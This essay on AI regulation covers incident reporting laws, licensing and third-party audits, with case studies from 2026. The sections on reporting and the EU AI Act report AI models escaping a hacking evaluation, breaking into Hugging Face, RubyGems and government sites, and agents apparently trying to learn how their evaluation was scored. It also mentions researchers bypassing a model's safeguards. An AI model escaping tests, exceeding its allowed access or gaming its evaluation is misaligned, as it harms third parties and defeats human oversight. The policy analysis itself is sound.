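The FDA took decades to work out what evidence to demand from drug companies. An agency that does not yet know what to measure in an AI model can start by making developers report what they know, which looks easier. Guha and colleagues give three reasons lawmakers like this approach. The firm collects and publishes the information, so the agency needs no laboratory. Officials can ask for everything "relevant" or "material" without knowing how a language model works. Lawmakers also have less to agree on. If they can't agree that police use of facial recognition does more harm than good, they can't ban it, but they can still make police departments disclose it if they agree that the public should know.

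These savings are mostly in writing the rule. The agency must still decide exactly what to ask, receive, read and check the reports, and act on what it finds, and it can fail at each step.

### Asking for something firms can supply

Disclosure rules can call for information that does not exist. A US government council asks developers in its guidelines to outline a project's potential impacts, but Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can predict them. A duty to explain why a model gave a particular answer is similarly hard to meet, because researchers do not agree on what counts as a good explanation. A company can still send the agency a report that appears to comply. Because the problem is technical uncertainty, more agency staff would not help until someone does the research.

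The definition of AI causes trouble for disclosure rules even when the facts are easy to find. In 2020 a presidential order required US federal agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI. An earlier attempt at such a list took about thirty Stanford students more than a year, because officials in different agencies meant different things by AI. After the order, at most half of the agencies known to use AI published a list. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to class its face scans of travellers as AI, and added them only after academics pointed out the omission. In New York City, officials worried that a proposed definition "would apply to every calculator and Excel document". These were public bodies describing their own work, and a company with competitors and lawyers has more reason to read a definition narrowly.

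### Reading and checking

An agency with too little capacity can run a disclosure system for years without knowing whether the disclosures are true. American food labels are an example. Shoppers can read them easily, but the FDA long ago stopped testing random samples of food against the labels. In 1994 Congress's auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

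Checking is the expensive part of disclosure, because finding false statements and omissions takes auditors or whistleblowers. However, an agency can check a sample instead of every record. If 2% of a developer's test records contradict its published account, a random sample of 150 records has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The agency needs legal access to the full set of records so that it can draw the sample itself, and the sample will not reveal tests that the developer never ran.

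Disclosure can also backfire. Guha and colleagues cite experiments in which advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest went on to give more biased advice, and their clients felt less comfortable rejecting it. People also stop reading warnings they see too often, such as California's notices about cancer-causing chemicals. Officials who receive hundreds of pages about every model could easily stop reading them too.

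### Two findings from finance

Guha and colleagues contrast two studies of whether disclosure works without an enforcer. Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2013) studied the switch to international accounting standards, which the EU required of listed companies from 2005. If better accounts make investors more confident, shares should become easier to trade. This happened mainly in five European countries that had strengthened the enforcement of accounting rules at about the same time, while other countries that adopted the standards gained little. Companies that faced the stricter enforcement without switching standards saw similar improvements, so enforcement probably accounts for much of the benefit. But governments chose when to strengthen enforcement, and other reforms in those countries may have contributed.

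Colleen Honigsberg (2019), one of Guha's co-authors, found that American hedge funds reported their performance more accurately after they had to disclose more, even without regulatory enforcement. The funds first changed their internal governance, for instance by hiring a different auditor. Hedge fund investors are mostly institutions and rich people, who can understand a filing or pay someone who does, and can move their money elsewhere if they dislike what they read.

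Few expert readers of AI disclosures can both check them and respond by withdrawing money. Academics, journalists and evaluators such as METR understand the documents, but they usually cannot check them against a developer's records, and they have no money to withdraw. Large business customers can change suppliers, but they care mainly about risks to themselves. Shareholders are most like hedge fund investors, but they too have little reason to worry about harm the company will never pay for. Shareholders can sue over false financial statements, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties under California's SB 53.

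The accounting result is therefore the better guide to AI rules that protect the general public. It applies even more strongly to confidential incident reports, because the officials who receive them may be their only expert readers.

### The reporting laws in force

In July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) note that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI system has broken out of a test, and the federal framework for reviewing models before release is unpublished.

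| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| What can follow | The office can pass reports to other officials; the Attorney General can sue | The Attorney General can sue | The AI Office can demand records and test the model; the Commission can restrict it or fine the developer |
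| Position in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Requests for information sent; no formal investigation announced |

Besides requiring incident reports, SB 53 makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish for managing catastrophic risks, and it forbids materially false statements about those risks. It also protects safety employees who report a serious danger, and requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously inside the company. The Office of Emergency Services has no power to inspect a developer, so an employee may be its best chance of learning that a report is false.

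California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law. The office that receives them must publish anonymised summaries, but only from 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports it has received or what it did with them.

The state may receive few reports, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, which also starts in 2027, use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of 2026's breakouts has clearly met it. A state might therefore receive no report when one company's AI system breaks into another's computers, and the fault would lie in the rule rather than the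 enforcer.

The EU asks for more, requiring developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents together with possible corrective measures. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This assurance removes one reason not to report, but a company may still fear bad publicity.

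Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost business. If it stays silent, a regulator will find out with probability q and impose a fine F. Reporting is cheaper when

qF > $20 million.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a company would save money by not reporting an incident even if it were certain to be caught. The EU can fine a company with annual revenue of $40 billion up to $1.2 billion, so reporting is cheaper once the chance of discovery exceeds about 1.7%. This is the most favourable case for the EU, because it assumes the maximum fine and a clear duty to report. Customers may also punish a company for hiding an incident, which gives it more reason to report under either law.

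### The break-in at Hugging Face

The EU's reporting system was first seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. Stan describes how they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's working systems. METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

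Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI published an account of the break-in and also informed the AI Office. That seems to conflict with the European lawmaker Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Both could be true if OpenAI informed the office no earlier than it published its account. In either case, there was an information asymmetry because the office depended on the company to tell it what had happened. The office also could not compel answers because its powers had not yet taken effect.

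OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably leaves out the attack. Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI had to report it, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

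An earlier incident shows the harm that the uncertainty can cause. In May, OpenAI's systems got into RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers. The library's operators suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed its part and said its systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

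A Commission spokesperson then told the news site Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report, though the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes the incident as recently discovered, so OpenAI may not have known in May that its systems were responsible. A firm cannot report incidents it has not noticed, so to find those, the agency would have to ask how well the firm monitors its systems.

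Governments outside the EU also heard late. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell Australia that one of the company's AI agents had breached a government website for health insurance statistics, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before completing its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and only did so when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The new American state laws name a recipient and set a deadline, which would help with delays like these if the definition of an incident were wide enough.

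### Whether the AI Act covers testing

The legal dispute that followed was about the model's stage of development. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that the Act is product legislation built around the moment something is placed on the market. On that view, a company could have no obligations to the EU over an accident with an unreleased model, even if the accident caused real damage.

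The Commission replies that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This reading fits the purpose of the duty, since release is too late for a company to start considering loss of control. But a court may give more weight to the wording of the exemption. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that does not settle the matter, because OpenAI had planned a closed test and its models left it. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for any model that was already on sale at the time of the test.

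An AI Office that does nothing about such incidents has drifted from its mandate if the Commission is right that the mandate covers testing, but not if the critics are right that legislators left testing out.

### What the regulators did

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 developers on 24 August. The requests covered security, independent outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

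OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission's further questions, which Uuk summarised in November, cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, what the companies have changed since, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

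Officials read the documents, noticed what was missing and asked for it, despite the office's small staff. Their actions show no sign of capture, and they did better than the usual picture of an agency that only files what it receives. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, by comparison, had accepted the bank's own description of its cash shortage as "operational".

It is less clear whether the office can check the answers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and switched to another. He suggests that regulators spell out what they might require, such as no internet access until the developer has dealt with the safety problem. Benifei thinks the office has the legal powers it needs but wants the Commission to give it more political backing, money and expertise.

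On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than four months had passed since the break-in. The Commission spent part of that time waiting for its powers to begin and for the companies to answer. The rest of the delay could be due to a small staff, care over a first case on uncertain legal ground, or fear of a dispute with Washington, but the dates alone do not show which.

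California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state did not need a confidential incident report to bring the case, because most of the evidence was already public in OpenAI's own account and METR's investigation. In the EU, a developer that the Commission fines can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice, which could lead to a ruling on testing.

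## Licensing and the power to refuse

When the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents insufficient, it had to write to both companies again and wait for answers while their models stayed on sale. Under a licensing law, a developer that sends an incomplete answer about a new model cannot sell the model until it sends a better answer, so the developer loses sales during the delay.

### What a veto is worth

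Suppose a new model would earn $300 million a month, and its developer would lose $50 million in business if officials saw the model's unpublished test records. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not persuade the developer to hand them over. An agency that can withhold approval could make keeping the records secret more expensive than disclosing them by delaying the model for just over five days. The agency doesn't have to prove that anything is wrong, and it can treat a missing test as grounds for refusal, which gives developers a reason to run tests they would prefer to avoid.

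However, this leverage depends on what the release is worth to the developer, not on what officials ask for. If delaying a release costs the developer $300 million a month, officials can extract any concession that would cost it less, such as better safety tests, cheap software for the army or a chatbot that describes the president more favorably. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, predicts that such a choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" is probably too strong, since the FDA has long refused drugs mostly on medical grounds. But the FDA also gave review vouchers to companies that had agreed to lower their prices, which is an example of using approval for political ends.

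### The case for approval before release

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues argue that models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that copies can spread quickly. They discuss licensing as one way to make developers deal with these problems early.

The alternative is to let developers release models freely and withdraw the dangerous ones. Suppose one new model in 50 is dangerous and would do $20 billion of damage before officials withdrew it. If a review catches half of the dangerous models, it prevents an average of

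0.02 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $200 million

of damage per model. This justifies the review if the delay costs $100 million per model. If the review catches only one dangerous model in ten, it prevents $40 million and is not worth the delay. Safe models that officials wrongly refuse would weaken the case further. The case is strongest for open models, which anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

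### Where the comparison with drugs fails

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, who wrote the study of the FDA's reputation, define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple copy of the FDA's system would suit frontier models badly.

One difficulty is defining the product, because a model, unlike a pill, keeps changing after its release. An official who has approved one version must decide which updates, further training or connections to other software make it a new product.

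Carpenter and Ezell also point to Knightian uncertainty, in which people cannot put probabilities on the possible outcomes. Researchers can calculate how many patients a clinical trial needs to detect a given difference in deaths, but nobody can calculate how many AI test sessions would rule out a kind of harm that no one has thought of.

AI can also harm people who have never used it, whereas most drugs endanger mainly the people who take them. A model can do this harm before its developer applies for approval, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. An AI licensor might therefore have to control risky tests as well as releases, just as the FDA controls whether American drug companies can start trials on people. It would also have to decide whom to hold responsible, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, while a drug application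 has a single sponsor.

Approval should therefore carry over best to a fixed product that one company sells for one purpose and whose failures appear in tests. Software that reads brain scans comes close to this, unlike a general-purpose model. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out licences for frontier models. They hope that other forms of AI regulation and better testing methods will help officials learn what such a licence should require.

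Guha and colleagues doubt that licensing is technically or institutionally feasible at present. Officials need a standard for refusing a model, and researchers have not agreed on one. If the law said only that models must be "safe", officials would decide what this means one applicant at a time, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby over each decision.

The agency would also need many experts, but according to Stanford University's AI Index, only 0.7% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into government in 2021. An understaffed disclosure agency can leave reports unread, but a licensing agency has to decide on every application. If its staff can properly review one model a month and developers submit two, the queue grows by 12 models a year unless officials review less thoroughly.

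### How the FDA clears AI devices

The FDA has been deciding for years whether particular AI products may go on sale. By mid-2025 it had publicly listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, mostly software that analyses medical images. About 97% of them reached the market through a procedure called 510(k). The maker names a similar device that is already legally on sale, called the predicate, and argues that its own is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.

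Officials may have cleared the predicate itself because it resembled an older device. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced these chains in 2023 and found that more than a third of the AI devices they studied went back to a predicate without AI. Quality can also decline along a long chain. Suppose officials accept a new device if its accuracy is at most two percentage points below its predicate's. Accuracy could then fall from 90% to 80% in five generations, even though every device passed.

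Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, read the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, in which makers run the software on old records instead of following new patients. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study. For 93 devices, the summaries did not report tests at more than one hospital. Wu and colleagues also trained their own programs to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays, which did worse at hospitals other than the one that supplied the training data. The FDA's reviewers may have seen evidence that the summaries omit, but doctors who buy the devices usually have not.

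Later research found similar gaps. In 2024 Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published clinical validation of 521 authorised AI devices and found none for 226 of them. In 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues checked 950 devices against recall notices and found that sixty had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common reason was wrong measurements or diagnoses, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not gone through a clinical trial.

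Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investor pressure to launch early could explain this, but these companies probably also sell more units, so users have more chances to notice a fault. A recall can also be for a minor problem, and it means that someone found the fault and acted on it.

Congress created the 510(k) route for medical devices in 1976, so the FDA has not necessarily drifted from its mandate by using it. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, advising the FDA at its request, concluded that the law did not make this route a reliable screen for safety and effectiveness, so the fault is mostly in the law.

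The FDA can demand much more when a device has no predicate. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation, after a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can also approve a maker's plan for future software updates in advance, so the maker does not have to apply again for each one. This works if the maker can predict what an update will do. A new version of a frontier model may have abilities that the old one lacked, which is the main reason for reviewing it. A licensor would still be tempted to rely on likeness, as the FDA does, and approve the new version because the previous one caused no trouble.

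### From a voluntary review to a ban

The United States began to control the release of frontier models in 2026 without passing a licensing law. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that officials feared what criminals or foreign governments might do with it. President Trump had promised to remove restrictions on AI, but on 2 June he responded with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

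An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days with each model. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Trump rejected that draft for fear of stifling innovation, and that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

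On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for selected organisations, had fewer. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny access to both versions to all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the department's letter did not explain the danger in any detail.

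The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic stood to gain from this result, though others could repeat the test. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences.

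On 26 June the government allowed Mythos to return to a group of American companies and federal agencies, more than 100 in all according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the process as an official would describe a licence, writing that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

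Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more of programmers' harmless requests. It promised government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have agreed to some of this anyway. But it made these promises on the day it got its product back, which suggests that the veto gave officials leverage.

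### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI agreed to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 without a legal order, after a request from the two White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but called it the best route to a wide release. The wide release came on 9 July, after the administration agreed.

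The White House announced on 3 August that the framework for voluntary reviews was finished. The next day it showed the document to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state of the art". It excludes open models, even though they cannot be recalled once released. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, adds that the framework has no procedure for reporting incidents to the public. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes an industry worry that companies that were not at the meeting may decide against a review they know so little about.

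The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the documents. The government released 132 pages in September, but officials had blacked out almost everything of substance (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Officials also reached an agreement with the nonprofit that month but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

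### CAISI's independence

The government's own testing centre, CAISI, could have given the public a technical account of these decisions. It tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. But De Mooy notes that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help run the centre. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed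 to be closer to decisions on AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The critics in that story fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the centre's closeness to the president to bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Nobody has publicly identified an altered finding, but the centre no longer publishes its results, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice one.

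### Safety or retaliation

The administration justified the June ban on the national security grounds that hostile users might get past Fable's safeguards. The administration's critics come from both left and right. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, warns of hypothetical cases in which a president secretly gives his own party early access to a model before an election, or holds back a rival of a company his family has invested in. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to create something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor did.

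Some critics suspect that the ban was also a punishment. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The technical grounds for the June ban also appear weak, which adds to the suspicion.

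There is also evidence against an older grudge as the motive. OpenAI, which had a contract with the same department, faced restrictions two weeks later, and Anthropic got its models back after 19 days. Anthropic's refusal to pause the release could by itself explain the severity of the order. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, and Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models under a transparent process set by law. Because there were no published criteria to check Fable against, outsiders can only guess at the motive from the history of the dispute.

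### Whose orders the agencies followed

The Commerce Department may have exceeded the authority Congress gave it when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable. It acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the act applies. The regulation cited in the department's letter concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, while the ban covered foreign nationals from every country. Giving a foreigner in America a program's source code can count as an export, but Fable's users see only its answers. The department could reply that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enormous numbers of answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the department's reading of the law.

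If the doubts are justified, the department took power that Congress had not given it, but it may still have done what the president wanted. The Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction between the ban and the order of 2 June. However, the order's disclaimer limits only what that section authorises, not the department's use of other powers, and White House offices asked OpenAI for similar restrictions. The department therefore seems more likely to have been obeying the president than pursuing its own aims.

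CAISI's case is simpler because it has no statute of its own, and so hardly any mandate from Congress to depart from. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing, but they could not point to a legal duty to publish. If the White House wants CAISI to stay silent, its staff are obeying the only principal that has given them clear instructions.

The leading developers may also have influence. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the president told agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentioned no other group. It argues that large firms may prefer informal deals with the White House to a general law, because "trusted partners" could get early access to new models while the deals last. Companies sent back edits to a draft of the framework. A charge of capture requires that the edits moved the framework away from the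 public interest, which is impossible to judge while both versions are secret. Anthropic also went 19 days without its best models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry controls the process.

Congress could settle who the principal is by passing a law. Older statutes are a weak basis for a compulsory scheme because the Supreme Court has required since 2022 that agencies have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding questions of great economic or political importance.

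### How China approves generative AI

In China, under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must undergo a security assessment and file its service with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The company cannot launch the service until the authorities accept the filing, so the system works as licensing.

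The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, makes the decision. A company first applies to the CAC's provincial office with its own safety assessment, its test questions and a list of blocked keywords. Officials there study the documents, try out the service and pass the application to the national office.

A 2024 technical standard, which has since become a national standard, sets the pass marks. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including calls to overthrow the state, ethnic discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Testers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit discourages developers from making a model refuse everything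 in order to pass.

These tests check what a model writes, not whether it could help someone break into a power station's computers, so a model could pass easily and still pose the danger that worried American officials about Mythos. If China's leaders mainly want to control speech, the CAC is serving its principal faithfully. Chinese developers can at least read the pass marks before applying, which American developers outside the August meeting could not do.

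The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Products that only connect to an accepted model can usually go through a simpler local registration, and several hundred have done so. The CAC does not publish a list of refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it refuses.

Most of what outsiders know about local discretion comes from companies. An employee of an AI firm in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the firm's first application had failed for reasons that were not very clear. The firm asked other companies what to change and passed on its second attempt. The process took months. This one firm's experience suggests that applications are not always decided by the published pass marks.

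The provincial offices also answer to both the national CAC, which wants no embarrassing answers from chatbots, and local leaders, who want AI companies to grow. Some cities pay a bonus to firms whose models win acceptance. A provincial official might therefore help a weak applicant through, or demand more than the standard requires because she would share the blame for a scandal. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that Chinese regulators have generally been lenient towards AI firms because the leadership wants growth. The rising number of approvals is consistent with her view, but it could also mean that companies have learned what the censors will accept.

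## Audits by third parties

A law that relies on private auditors puts a second agent between the regulator and the firm, so the regulator has to supervise both the firm and the auditor who reports on it. China's provincial offices are in a similar position between the national regulator and the companies, and they have interests of their own.

Much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In most audits, including those of company accounts and those required by New York City's hiring law, the audited firm chooses and pays. The state can instead assign an auditor to each firm and fix the fee, or do the checking itself, as bank supervisors do. Direct checking leaves the regulator as the only agent, with no separate auditor, but it requires staff that most AI regulators do not have.

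### Paying for a clean report

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019). In response, the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state's pollution board.

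Many auditors probably skipped measurements because plants paid them too little for a proper audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. The rules looked strict, since the board recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But the board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality, which gave auditors even less reason to be accurate.

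In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the board changed the system for about half of 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities, chosen at random. They made four changes at these plants:

- The researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
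- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false figures fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low.

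| | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. Since the same firms reported more honestly under different terms, the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

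Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the fall as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because over 70% of the board's responses to pollution at more than ten times the limit were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's power, compared with under 10% when the excess was small.

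A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the average fall, which shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor who invented the readings would have kept more money.

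In 2015 the board adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state, using software to pick the auditor so that officials have no say. But as of 2019 it had not introduced the on-site re-checks. 3ie suggests the reason may have been a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. A plant in the reformed system cannot choose its auditor, but it can still offer a bribe to the one it is assigned, and nobody visits afterwards to compare the readings.

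### Which changes would work for AI

Paying auditors from a central pool would be the easiest change to copy. A regulator could charge each developer a fee and pay the auditors itself, and the fees would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Randomly assigning auditors suits hiring software, because many firms can calculate the same ratios. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and each needs months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors face such start-up costs. A regulator could assign an auditor for three years and then replace it, although the auditor would have more time to grow close to the company.

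Re-checks would need to be more frequent for frontier models. An auditor who falsifies reports on ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a re-check, has an 89% chance of facing at least one, while an auditor with a single client has only a 20% chance. The team doing the re-check would also need the same version of the model, because the developer may have changed it since the audit.

Bonuses for accuracy work only if someone can check the auditor's answer. A second team can check a bias calculation, or a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, by repeating it. Because that team cannot measure the true probability of a catastrophe, a bonus for matching its estimate would reward auditors for guessing what the team will say.

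### How New York narrowed its hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring decisions. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to define this phrase. After two rounds of public comment and two postponements, it issued final rules in April 2023 and began enforcing them that July.

Under the rules, the law covers software that produces a score or ranking only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, the interview 40% and the applicant's degree 20%. The law does not apply, because the score counts for no more than the interview. If the employer changes the weights to 41% for the score and 39% for the interview, it needs an audit.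 Applicants cannot see these weights, and the employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

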